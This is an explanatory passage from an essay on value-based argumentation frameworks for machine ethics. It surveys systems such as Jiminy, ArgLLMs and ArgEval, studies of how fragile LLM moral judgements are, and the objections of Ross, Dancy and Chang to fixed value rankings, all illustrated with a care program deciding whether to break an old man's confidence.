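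The agent learns to estimate the reward and the number of violations that each action will lead to, and it puts avoiding violations first. Unlike Jiminy, which recommends actions in advance, this system can learn from uncertain outcomes. Alcaraz's tests measure how well the agent does its task while following norms, but not whether taxi companies, police and passengers would accept its decisions.

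Alcaraz also points out that Jiminy discourages stakeholders from being open. A manufacturer may have to reveal how its product works or what agreements it has made, and others can use this against it. Pardo, van der Torre and Yu, in *Advanced Intelligent Systems and Reasoning*, identify a related weakness, that stakeholders don't control how Jiminy uses their norms. In their proposed Dialogue Jiminy, an avatar could make a claim, ask another avatar for its reasons, attack those reasons, or concede. Each avatar could then choose which norms to use and when, but the outcome would also depend on how well it argues. A company that can spend more on its avatar's strategy could have an advantage over a household.

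The University of Luxembourg is developing this idea in the DJ4ME project, which runs from 2025 to 2028. According to the university's *A DJ for Machine Ethics*, the system should also translate stakeholders' wishes into norms and explain decisions to them in ordinary language. The researchers plan to use language models for this and to test the system on autonomous cars and food recommendations, according to the university's *Organization* page. In April 2026, the only paper on the project's *Publications* page was the original one from 2023.

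## Language models as the source of arguments

The Luxembourg researchers hope to use language models to turn people's wishes into norms, which people have so far done by hand. People also chose the arguments in the fox case, assigned values to Frolov's two speakers and built Hal's transition diagram. A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, can write arguments on almost any subject in seconds. But its explanation of an answer may not match how it produced that answer.

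*Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a language model write the arguments and record which ones attack or support others, while a separate formal procedure computes which ones to accept. Each argument links to its source text so that a person can check it. If someone changes the graph of arguments, the procedure recalculates every result. For example, a system might recommend a medicine based on two arguments, that the symptoms match a condition and that the medicine treats it. A physician who knows that the patient can't safely take the medicine can add this as an attack on the second argument, which may reverse the recommendation.

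### One question, stage by stage

Suppose the old man tells the care program in confidence that he has stopped his heart tablets because they make him dizzy. His daughter then asks whether he is taking them. The designers have ranked health first, confidentiality second and independence third, and a language model builds the graph:

1. Options: the model reads both messages and proposes two answers. The program can tell the daughter, or it can refer her to her father and urge him to ring his doctor.
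2. Arguments: telling her would get him back on his tablets (t). A doctor could prescribe tablets that don't make him dizzy (d). Telling her would betray his confidence (k).
3. Value labels: t and d promote health, and k protects confidentiality.
4. Attacks: t and k attack each other. So do t and d, because the program can't both tell the daughter and refer her to her father.
5. Verdict: ordinary code applies the ranking. The attack from k on t fails, since health ranks higher, but t and d have the same value and defeat each other. The preferred extensions are {t} and {d, k}.
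6. Review: a person reads the graph and sees that the open question is which action serves his health better. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's way of breaking ties would favour d, which overrides no objection.

The model might make a mistake at any of the first four stages. Here are four plausible ones, each on its own:

| Mistake | Effect on the graph | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Misses an option | d is absent | tell the daughter |
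| Invents a fact | "The surgery is closed until Monday" defeats d | tell the daughter |
| Assigns the wrong value | d promotes independence, because the man makes the call himself | tell the daughter |
| Misses a conflict | t and d do not attack each other | tell the daughter, and urge him to ring |

Each mistake turns a tie into a clear instruction to break the man's confidence, even though the procedure works correctly. The invented fact is especially powerful because no ranking of values can block its attack. A reviewer who looks for its source will find none, but the missing option is harder to spot because it leaves nothing in the graph to check.

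### ArgLLMs and ArgLLM-App

The best-known systems of this kind use scores instead of values. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) introduces ArgLLMs, which judge whether claims are true. The language model writes one argument for a claim and one against it, and in deeper versions does the same for each of those arguments. It then gives each argument a base score. The DF-QuAD formula combines these scores, and the system classifies the claim as true if the claim's final strength is above 0.5.

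In their illustration, the claim is that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The supporting argument, that his works were controversial, scores 0.85. The opposing argument, that precise historical records aren't available, scores 0.70. The claim's final score is 0.75. DF-QuAD gives that result only if the claim started at about 0.71, so the two arguments raised it by only about 0.04. If it had started at a neutral 0.5, it would have ended at 0.575.

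If a claim starts neutral and has one argument on each side, its final strength is above 0.5 exactly when the supporting argument has the higher score, so the formula only compares two numbers that the model chose. If the model scores the health argument for telling the daughter at 0.7 and the confidentiality argument against it at 0.8, the claim that the program should tell her ends at 0.45. If the model swaps the scores, the claim ends at 0.55 and the program tells her. With a second layer of arguments, the formula does more than compare two scores, because an attacking argument can reduce the strength of a weak one, but the model writes and scores that layer too.

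Freedman and colleagues compared four versions of ArgLLMs with three baselines on claims from the question datasets TruthfulQA, StrategyQA and MedQA. Two baselines prompted the model directly, and the third prompted it to reason step by step before answering. They report performance comparable to the baselines, so the formal stage made the answers easier to explain and correct but not clearly more accurate. They call the explanations faithful because the verdict follows from the graph. This is an advantage over a model's own account of its reasoning, but the graph doesn't show why an argument scored 0.85. Freedman and colleagues did not tune the cut-off of 0.5, and they acknowledge that scoring an argument is quite subjective.

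*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) turns the method into a web application for any yes-or-no question, such as whether Ukraine will join the EU before 2030. Users choose whether the graph has one or two layers and allow up to four supporters and four attackers for each argument. They can then move a slider to change an argument's score, add their own arguments, or upload documents for the model to draw on, and the app updates the verdict after each change.

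Users also choose one of three formulas. Two of them, DF-QuAD and Potyka's quadratic energy model, gave opposite answers about the late heart tablets from the same scores. A user could therefore reverse a moral verdict by changing the formula, without changing any argument. The paper presents a demonstration and gives no figures on accuracy or on how well users find mistakes.

### ArgEval and corrections that carry over

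An ArgLLM builds a new graph for every question, so a mistake that a user corrects in one answer may recur in later ones. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) addresses this with ArgEval, which builds one general graph for each option and reuses it. Dejl, Williams and Toni tested it on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour.

A language model first reads clinical guidelines and lists the possible treatments. For each treatment, it writes arguments for and against, scores them and states when each argument applies. For instance, an argument against surgery might apply only to patients below a certain level of general fitness. When a patient's case comes in, the model only extracts the relevant facts. Code then removes the arguments that don't apply, and DF-QuAD scores each treatment.

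Dejl and colleagues drew on four guidelines and kept nine treatments. They created 360 fictional patients by combining age, fitness, tumour location, a genetic marker and sex, which should make no difference. An algorithm whose rules an oncologist had reviewed labelled each treatment for each patient as recommended, maybe recommended or not recommended. They used two open models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B, and compared eight versions of ArgEval with the plain models and with ArgLLMs adapted to the task:

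| Method | Label match, gpt-oss-20b | Label match, Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 87.8% | 86.3% |
| Adapted ArgLLMs, four versions | 84.3–86.8% | 82.2–86.2% |
| ArgEval, eight versions | 44.3–84.9% | 62.8–88.2% |

ArgEval's versions ranged from slightly better than either plain model to far worse. Dejl and colleagues think the results varied this much because a flaw in a general graph affects every patient. The versions in which the model also scored each treatment in advance did especially badly, probably because a treatment with a high starting score may still be wrong for a particular patient.

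The label-matching measure is lenient because its ranges overlap. A score from 0.5 to 1 matches "recommended", one from 0.25 to 0.75 matches "maybe", and one from 0 to 0.5 matches "not recommended". As printed, these ranges let a score of exactly 0.5, the starting score in the better versions of ArgEval, match all three labels. A second measure, which compares how each method ranks the treatments, doesn't have this problem. Every version of the adapted ArgLLMs beat the plain model on that measure, although none did on matching labels.

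The most interesting result came from correcting a single case, which raised the match across all the patients from 80.1% to 87.8%. Dejl and colleagues chose a version with moderate results, which had ranked two unsuitable treatments too highly for one patient. For one treatment, they slightly changed the scores of the arguments. For the other, they clarified the descriptions of two facts that the model had failed to extract. A correction for one patient is likely to help many others here because the patients differ in only a few respects, whereas real patients vary more. Dejl and colleagues also already knew the right answer for the case they corrected.

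If the care program wrongly treats a missed tablet as harmless, correcting that error should help all its clients. But if the old man lowers the score of an argument from health because he values his privacy more, and that change carries over, it would also affect clients who would want their children to know. A VAF keeps these two kinds of correction separate because everyone can share the same arguments while each person has their own ordering of values.

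### Few systems use a value ordering

Neither ArgLLMs nor ArgEval was tested on moral questions. Freedman and colleagues checked claims, Dejl and colleagues recommended treatments, and three of the ArgLLMs researchers have adapted the method to forecasting. It is very hard to find published systems from 2025 and 2026 that pair a language model with an explicit value ordering and let a formal procedure apply that ordering.

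Several projects cover parts of this approach. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) applies a value-based argumentation framework to a legal dispute, with values such as customer protection, fairness and system security. The example assumes a court's ordering of these values, and no language model builds the argument graph. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) connects language models to Dung's framework and the grounded extension, which do not account for values. *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) uses ethical frameworks to guide the model's prompt, but the model gives the verdict itself.

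Liu and colleagues found that models only partly follow a value ordering given in the prompt, so prompting is a weak substitute for a VAF. In a VAF, the ordering determines exactly which attacks succeed, but this guarantee applies only to the arguments and labels the model supplies.

### Weak points before the verdict

The model needs a list of values to label arguments, and the lists researchers have used vary widely in length. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) uses 301 values to label the arguments in models' answers. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reduces 267 values to 48, partly by hand. In *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026), a model found 2,288 distinct values in everyday dilemmas, and an algorithm grouped these values into 175 categories, then 33, then four.

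A list of 2,288 values is too long for anyone to rank, while a list of four is easy. But with only four values, health and confidentiality might both fall under "Security & Stability", and then no ordering of the four could decide between telling the daughter and keeping the secret. The choice of list therefore helps determine which conflicts a ranking can settle.

The model also has to work out what a value requires in a particular situation. Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Ethical Alignment* with a benchmark called AMAeval, which divides moral reasoning into deriving a precept from a value and checking whether an action satisfies that precept. In one scenario, a terminally ill patient wants a doctor called Lucas to help him die. The value of sanctity yields the precept that Lucas should uphold the sanctity of life, and helping the patient die would violate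 it.

Eighteen openly available models wrote their own reasoning for both steps, and a smaller model, trained on people's ratings, graded it. Nearly all of them did worse at deriving precepts than at applying them:

| Model | Good derivations | Good applications |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 70% | 97% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 80% | 98% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 47% | 90% |

These percentages are rough, because the grader matched people's ratings on only 75% of the test items for each step. Galatolo and colleagues also left out commercial models and models trained to reason at length, so the best current systems may do better. If the pattern holds, it is a problem for the division of labour, because a formal procedure can do much of the work of applying a precept but can't work out what confidentiality requires when a man has stopped taking his heart tablets.

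Recording which arguments attack which is also difficult. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) asked four models from 2024 to rank arguments by strength from the text of debates, without the graphs. They then measured how well these rankings correlated with those of QuAD, an older method related to DF-QuAD, which had the full graph. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean no relation.

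With a plain request, the average correlation was 0.11. With worked examples and instructions to reason step by step, it reached 0.46 on short debates from an online encyclopedia and 0.35 on the jury's arguments in the play *Twelve Angry Men*. Rankings were worse for the play's longer acts than for its shortest.

These results are a reason to evaluate arguments with a formula, but they also suggest that models may miss some of the relations the formula needs. Sanayei and colleagues gave every argument the same starting weight, so the formula's ranking depended only on attacks and supports. A model that sensibly ranked a silly but unanswered argument low would have scored worse for it, so the results don't show that the models judged the arguments badly.

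The way someone tells a story can also change a model's judgement. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and had a separate model rewrite them without changing the conflict. Four models then judged who was at fault. Small edits, such as changing an irrelevant detail, altered 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as changed when the models judged the original text again. Retelling the story from a different point of view altered 24.3%.

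The form of the request mattered even more. The researchers asked for the verdict first, asked for the explanation first, or gave no instructions at all. A model gave the same verdict under all three conditions only 35.7% of the time. Part of this instability comes from the measurement, since another model sorted the free-form answers into categories, and the human checkers agreed with each other on only 66% of a sample.

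This study measured verdicts, so it doesn't show how much an argument graph would change. But a model that gives a different verdict when the daughter tells the story may also propose different arguments. The care program would then apply the same ranking to two different graphs and give two different answers.

Some people have a reason to influence which arguments the model sees. Cisneros-Velarde (2026), in *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, wrote 132 simple arguments on 30 disputed historical, political and religious questions, all favouring one side of each question. Llama 3.3-70B agreed with that side on 3% of the questions when asked directly, and on 47% after reading the arguments as a block of text. Across five models, the one-sided arguments never reduced agreement, though most answers that began as negative or neutral stayed that way. Arguments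 borrowed from other questions worked less well, so the models were responding to the content and not simply following the user's lead.

Always asking for arguments on both sides gives a system some protection, but the manufacturer of the care program could still supply the system with documents about the dangers of missed medicine and none about privacy. The model might then write a strong case for telling the daughter and a token case against. A reviewer would see arguments on both sides and might not notice the imbalance.

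Someone who controls which considerations enter the graph can reach results that someone who controls only their ranking cannot. *Choosing the Lens* (2026) gives a formal example in which each attack depends on the perspectives of the arguments involved. When every perspective is active, no order of priority makes a certain argument acceptable, because its attacker shares its perspective. When only two of the perspectives are active, the same argument is accepted because it belongs to the only preferred extension.

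### Training a model to argue well

One solution to weak arguments is to train the model to write better ones. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tried this in *Consistency Is Not Validity* with Gemma-4 4B, a small model from Google. They took dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels and had the model argue each one from five ethical positions, such as utilitarianism and care ethics. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, then compared them in pairs, in both orders, and training rewarded the answers it preferred.

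The trained model was more decisive, but its judgement did not improve:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gives indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with whichever person is telling the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

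The first row covers only deliberately ambiguous dilemmas. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict will use the easiest premise available, which is usually the one in the user's question. Four well-chosen examples in the prompt reduced the first figure to 2.1% without any training, but made the model accept the user's framing in 29% of posts.

The experiments used only one size of model and ran each version of the training once. Two variations on the method produced the same split between consistency and judgement, which makes chance a less likely explanation. A fable's moral is also only a rough proxy for moral judgement. Even so, a designer who tested the care program only by swapping the order of its options would have concluded that training had improved it.

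A value-based argumentation framework (VAF) always returns the same extensions for the same graph and value ordering, whether or not the arguments are any good. Consistent verdicts are therefore no evidence that the graph is right.

The study prepared its dilemmas by having a language model extract each one and encode its two duties in logic. The solver Z3 then checked that each duty could be met alone but not both together, and 156 of 185 dilemmas passed. Because Z3 checked only the encoding, it could not detect when the model had misread a chapter of the novel. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues add that, unlike Bench-Capon's orderings, the encoding cannot express that one duty outweighs another, and they suggest weighted constraints as a remedy.

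### Does the formal stage correct the model?

A formal stage can correct some errors. Z3 rejected 29 dilemmas that didn't have the required structure. In an ArgLLM, the verdict can't contradict the arguments and scores in the graph, whereas a model reasoning in prose may list good objections and then give a verdict that doesn't take them into account. A VAF would also stop the care program from ranking health above confidentiality in one conflict and below it in the next.

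But the procedure takes its arguments, labels and attacks as given, so it corrects none of the four mistakes in the care example, and its orderly output may make people less suspicious of them. Asking the same model to score its own arguments is a poor safeguard, because a model that treats the surgery as closed will probably score that argument highly. Combining arguments from several models might help, as Vasileiou and colleagues point out, provided the models don't make the same mistakes.

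They also cite a study by Li and colleagues, in which language models did well on separate steps of preparing an argumentative essay but worse when the researchers chained the steps together. If a pipeline had five independent stages, each right 90% of the time, it would get all five right only 59% of the time. Some errors wouldn't affect the verdict, and a reviewer might catch others, so the figure only illustrates how quickly mistakes can accumulate.

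The published results fit the view that the formal stage mainly organises what the model provides. ArgLLMs did about as well as their baselines, and ArgEval's results depended heavily on the quality of its general graphs. ArgEval improved after an expert saw where the mistake was and corrected it. Being able to make such corrections is still useful, because nobody can correct a single argument inside a plain language model.

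A proper test on moral questions would have to separate the two stages. Researchers could have a model and a group of people each build a graph for every dilemma, then have both the model and a formal procedure give a verdict from each graph. If the procedure did well with people's graphs and badly with the model's, the model's arguments would be at fault. If the model reached the same verdicts as the procedure from the same graphs, the procedure would make decisions easier to inspect without making them better.

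Moral dilemmas have no answer key like the one for glioblastoma, so the researchers would also need a standard to compare the verdicts with. Each participant could rank the values before seeing the dilemmas, and afterwards judge whether the arguments were relevant, true and complete. Asking for the ranking first matters because, as Bodanza and Freidin found, people adjust their values to suit the conclusion they already favour. The researchers should also give the model each dilemma as told by each person involved, and measure how much the graph and the verdict change.

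Finally, the test would have to include the people meant to catch mistakes. Vasileiou and colleagues ask whether checking arguments saves time compared with working alone, whether the joint decisions contain fewer errors, whether people can find and fix mistakes, and whether the system reduces mental effort. Researchers could answer the third question by planting faults like the four in the care example and counting how many reviewers find each one. Reviewers who see only the finished graph will probably overlook the missing option more often than the other faults, so some reviewers should write down their own options before they see the model's.

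## Whether ordering values solves the weighing problem or moves it

Suppose reviewers catch every fault in the care program's graph, including the missing option. The program now has sensible arguments, accurate facts and a complete record of the conflicts, but the graph alone doesn't determine whether it should favor health or confidentiality. Everyone agreed that telling the daughter would help the old man's heart and break his confidence. They disagreed about which matters more, and the designers had given the program an answer to that question before it ran.

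A critic can argue that value-based argumentation leaves the hard moral question unanswered and passes it to the people who list the values, label each argument, and rank the values. The listing and labelling attract less scrutiny than the ranking because they look like preparation.

Researchers concede much of this. Atkinson and Bench-Capon treat choosing the values as part of formulating the problem, which comes before any argument about it. Some researchers have taken their list of values from a general theory, such as Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values, but lists made for a single problem remain common. In discussing the speed-camera debate, Atkinson and Bench-Capon add that a proposal's success often depends on whether its proposers have judged the public mood correctly. A government needs to know which value people currently put first, but that doesn't settle which value should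 come first.

In *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, a bank and a customer argue over an unauthorised payment, and the example assumes that courts put customer protection first. The customer's arguments that promote this value therefore beat every argument that attacks them. The ranking largely settles the dispute before the framework is applied.

### One value against three

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that some researchers represent a person's value system as an ordering and others as a set of weights. The two representations are more similar than they appear. The comparison below is an illustration, not a published result.

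Suppose the argument for telling the daughter promotes health, and three objections promote confidentiality, independence and the man's good relations with his daughter. The argument for telling attacks each of the three objections, and each of them attacks it. If the designers rank the values in that order, with health highest, every attack on the argument for telling fails, that argument defeats all three objections, and the program tells her. Ten more objections would not change the result if their values all ranked below health.

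A program that adds up weights may or may not agree:

| Weights for V1, V2, V3, V4 | For telling | Against telling | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 4, 2, 1 | 8 | 7 | tell the daughter |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 4 | 6 | keep quiet |

Both sets of weights put the four values in the same order, but only the weights 8, 4, 2, 1 reproduce the VAF's verdict, because each is greater than the sum of those after it. In a choice like this, an ordering of values acts like weights with that property.

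Designers who write "health before confidentiality" may not realize they have also decided that health outweighs confidentiality, independence and family relations together. Four values have sixteen combinations, and even with the order of the single values fixed, different weights can rank those combinations in fourteen ways, leaving ties aside. Someone who supplies only an ordering has in effect picked the most lopsided ranking, in which each value outweighs all the lower ones combined.

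Orderings and weights do not always agree. If each of the three lower values had three separate arguments behind it, the weights 8, 4, 2 and 1 would give 21 against telling the daughter and 8 for it, while the VAF would still favor telling her. Weights of 64, 16, 4 and 1 would restore the agreement, with 64 for telling her and 63 against. But if the number of arguments has no limit, no fixed weights will always agree with the ordering. The two methods also differ when both options promote the top value. The weighted totals then depend on whatever else is at stake, but a VAF returns two preferred extensions unless someone adds a rule for breaking ties, as the farmer with the boat had to.

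Ranking one value above any combination of others can be reasonable. Someone may believe that no amount of convenience justifies letting a person die, and an ordering expresses that belief better than weights do. But they should have a reason for the belief, and choosing a VAF for other purposes doesn't give them one.

### How a label can reverse the verdict

Suppose again that the man stopped taking his heart tablets because they made him dizzy. One designer labels the argument for telling his daughter "health", since the tablets protect his heart. Another thinks the daughter would only be making him follow a prescription that he has reason to dislike, and labels the argument "following doctors' orders", a value that both designers rank last. They agree on the facts, the attacks and the ranking. Under the second label, all three objections defeat the argument, so the program does not tell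 her.

The choice of label matters even more for one of the bank's arguments, that the customer negligently shared her login details. This argument carries the value "due diligence", which ranks below customer protection. But whether she shared the details is also a question of fact. If the argument carried the value "truth" instead, which every audience must rank first, no ranking could block its attacks.

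Atkinson and Bench-Capon's critical questions let people challenge a label by asking whether a goal really promotes the stated value. But their model of the speed-camera debate excludes the objection that the government wants cameras for the money from fines, not to save lives, because it disputes the justification for cameras and not the action itself. In a VAF, however, the justification determines the value, and the value determines which attacks succeed. For a government that ranks life first, freedom second and budget last, an argument for cameras based on life overrides the privacy objection, but an argument based on revenue loses to it.

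Verheij (2013), in *Arguments About Values*, traces the problem to the way a VAF lists which argument promotes which value without letting anyone reason about the list. His example is the Dutch tax deduction for mortgage interest. A liberal who believes in free markets can object that it inflates house prices. Yet the VVD, a liberal party one would expect to agree, defended the deduction fiercely, apparently because it softened high tax rates for people with high incomes. The deduction demotes one liberal value and promotes another, so the two sides can't explain their disagreement without saying which value they think is at stake.

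Verheij's solution uses DefLog, a logic that allows arguments for and against statements of the form "if A, then B". "Accepting this argument promotes health" becomes such a statement, so the two designers of the care program could argue about the label inside the system. He doesn't prove that his translation always matches a VAF, though he expects that someone could. His treatment of the Dutch example also wrongly counts the VVD's preference for low taxes as an argument against the claim that the deduction harms the free market, when it is only a reason to accept that harm.

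*A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) has each agent judge separately how far a proposition promotes or violates each value. Each agent also sets a limit for each value, and a proposition passes that agent's filter only if it meets every limit. An old man and his daughter, for example, could disagree openly about how badly sharing information about him with her would damage his privacy, but each would still have to decide where to set the limits.

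Arguing about labels is clearly better than assigning them without explanation. But two arguments about a label can tie, just as two arguments about a preference can, and then the program again cannot break the tie without outside input.

### Why a fixed ranking may be wrong

So far the critic has asked who chooses the ranking. Some philosophers doubt that any fixed ranking would be correct, whoever chose it.

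Ross (1930), in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, lists several duties, including keeping promises, helping others and not harming them. He calls these prima facie duties, meaning that each would settle what to do if nothing else of moral importance were at stake. Keeping a promise normally comes before helping others. But if I have promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose and could instead help accident victims, I should help the victims. Ross thinks no principle settles what to do when duties conflict. One has to study the situation and form an opinion, much as one judges whether a poem is beautiful on the whole when only some of its qualities are.

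A VAF with one value for promises and one for helping can't reproduce Ross's view, because the higher-ranked value always wins. Four values can, if they are ranked in this order: serious promises, great benefits, trivial promises, small benefits. This ordering gives Ross's answer for every pairing of a promise with a benefit. But the weighing now happens when someone labels a promise serious or trivial and a benefit great or small, and for Ross no rule can make that judgement.

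Ross's theory also resembles a VAF in that a promise we rightly break still counts, just as an overridden objection stays in the preferred extension. Skelton (2024) points out in *Hierarchy and Heterarchy in Ross's Theories of the Right and the Good* that, for Ross, we then owe the other person something to make up for breaking it. A VAF has no such rule, so the care program's designers have to add a separate norm that it should tell the man and apologise if it breaks his confidence.

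Philosophers disagree about whether Ross can say that one duty is generally more binding than another. David McNaughton argued that no coherent reading of the claim fits the rest of Ross's theory, and *Are Some Prima Facie Duties More Binding than Others?* (2010) offers one that is meant to fit. If it works, designers could use "promises normally come first" as a default that arguments in a particular case can defeat. Modgil's extended frameworks would suit this better than a VAF.

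Ross argued against simple rules for conflicting duties, but he ranked goods rigidly, holding that any amount of virtue is worth more than any amount of pleasure. Skelton finds this implausible, because preventing a great deal of pain seems to more than make up for a small loss of virtue. The same objection applies to any VAF that ranks virtue above relief from pain.

Jonathan Dancy, a British philosopher, goes further than Ross. He denies that duties have any general ranking, and also that a consideration must always count in the same direction. If I borrow a book from you, I normally have a reason to return it, but if I learn that you stole it from a library, I may have no such reason. A VAF can handle this case because designers can draw a new graph for each situation. It is harder for a VAF to handle changes in the importance of a value between situations. Suppose another client is dying,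 has refused further treatment, and asks that his children not be told. The ranking that puts health first for the old man would put it first here as well. Designers could write a narrow preference for each such case, but then the ranking would give little guidance about new ones.

Dancy might accept that consequence, since he doubts that morality depends on general principles. But the old man has a reason to resist it, because he needs some idea of what the program will do with what he says before he confides in it. A somewhat crude ranking that he has read may serve him better than a subtle judgement he can't predict.

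The American philosopher Ruth Chang questions whether values always allow the comparisons that a ranking needs. She argues that one option may be neither better than, worse than, nor equal to another, a relation she calls parity. For example, someone may be unable to decide between a career in law and one in philosophy. If the two were equally good, a slightly higher salary in law would make it the better choice. Often it doesn't, which means the two careers weren't equally good.

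Parity is a more serious problem for weights than for orderings. Two totals are either equal or unequal, and any small gain breaks a tie. An ordering can leave two values unranked. Their arguments then defeat each other, the VAF returns both options, and a small improvement to one does not change the result. This matches Chang's description of parity, unless someone adds the farmer's rule that ties go to the option with a further benefit.

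But the program still has to answer the daughter. Chang thinks people facing such a choice can give themselves a reason for one option by committing to it. It is hard to see what it would mean for a care program to do this, but the old man can, so the designers could ask him to choose in advance.

### What the replies achieve

Defenders of the method can point out that some conclusions are objectively acceptable, so nobody has to choose an ordering to reach them. In the example with four values, no conclusion is objectively acceptable. The argument for telling succeeds under the six orderings that put health first, and the three objections succeed under the other eighteen. This is typical of dilemmas in which the conflicting arguments all promote different values. The defenders' reply helps identify conclusions that aren't in dispute, but it doesn't help resolve the others.

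Equal treatment rules out far more orderings. Hal's case has four values, the life and the freedom of each person, and these have 75 possible orderings if we allow ties. If swapping Hal and Carla must leave the ordering unchanged, only three remain: life above freedom, freedom above life, and all four equal. Equal treatment settles how to rank people, but not whether life matters more than freedom. It doesn't help with the care program's main conflict, because the health and the confidentiality at stake both belong to the old man.

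Ross would add that people often have unequal claims on us, for example because we made a promise to one of them. The program accepted a confidence from the man but not from his daughter, and treating their interests alike would ignore that difference.

Another reply is that people can read an ordering and object to it. *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems* (Bench-Capon, 2019) illustrates this with a chess program playing for a team. The program can force a draw or play on in a position that loses against best play. The team needs a win, so the program should gamble on a mistake by its opponent. If it takes the draw, people can see from an argumentation system's records that it ranked its own result above the good of the team. Bench-Capon thinks such a preference may be hard to find in a complicated function that combines many criteria. He also thinks that "I maximised my expected utility"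 explains an action without excusing it, whereas people are used to judging excuses that refer to values.

This argument is good against leaving the choice to a large neural network but weaker against a short list of named weights, because "4, 3, 2, 1" is as easy to read as an ordering and contains more information. An ordering's advantage is that people can argue about whether health matters more than confidentiality without having to defend a number. Readers also need to see the labels, since someone who approves of "health first" may not know that the designers counted following a prescription as health.

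Ordering values moves the moral question, as the critic says. The argument for legibility is that people can now find the question and hold someone responsible for the answer. For a program that acts on behalf of others, this is a real improvement, provided that those people can also get the answer changed.

### Orderings as virtues and vices

Bench-Capon's paper also tries to say which orderings are good. Virtue ethics, a tradition that goes back to Plato, Aristotle and Confucius, judges actions by the virtues or vices they display. Bench-Capon found few if any software agents built on it, so he proposes treating virtues and vices as preferences among needs. He uses Maslow's hierarchy and distinguishes these preferences:

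- A selfish agent puts its own need above another's more basic need.
- An altruistic agent puts another's more basic need above its own.
- A sacrificial agent puts another's less basic need above its own more basic one.

An ethical agent must be altruistic and not selfish, and may be sacrificial but doesn't have to be. Designers can give a value-based argumentation framework (VAF) an ordering of values that meets these conditions.

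If life is a more basic need than freedom, and we leave out ties, six orderings put each person's life above that person's own freedom. Under the definitions, one is selfish, one is sacrificial, and the other four are acceptable. Those four differ on whose life comes first, which decides what Hal does when neither he nor Carla has money. Bench-Capon says it is normal to prefer one's own needs to another person's needs on the same level, so Hal may take the insulin. The ordering that Bench-Capon and Atkinson called morally correct in 2008 ranks the two lives equally, and under it Hal leaves the insulin and dies. A designer would have to choose between these two accounts of a good ordering.

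The definitions also help little with the care program, because they compare one person's needs with another's, and the conflict here is among the old man's own needs. Maslow's list does rank these needs, since trust is on the third level, independence is on the fourth, and health is presumably lower. But if the program gave priority to the lower levels, it would report even a missed cough tablet.

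Virtues can conflict as well. When the starving grasshopper asks the ant for food, altruism favours giving it, as the father does in the parable of the prodigal son. Justice favours refusing, so that others don't expect to live off those who work. Bench-Capon allows for some tolerance of a first offence, but he regards the choice between justice and tolerance as a matter of preference, which reveals something about the society that makes it. He also says that the designer supplies the virtues and their priority, and that the agent doesn't work them out.

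This account does give people better words for criticising an ordering, because calling a ranking selfish identifies what is wrong with it and citing its position among 24 alternatives does not. But the designers of the care program would still have to decide whether it should be discreet or caring when it can't be both, which is the same choice as the one between confidentiality and health.
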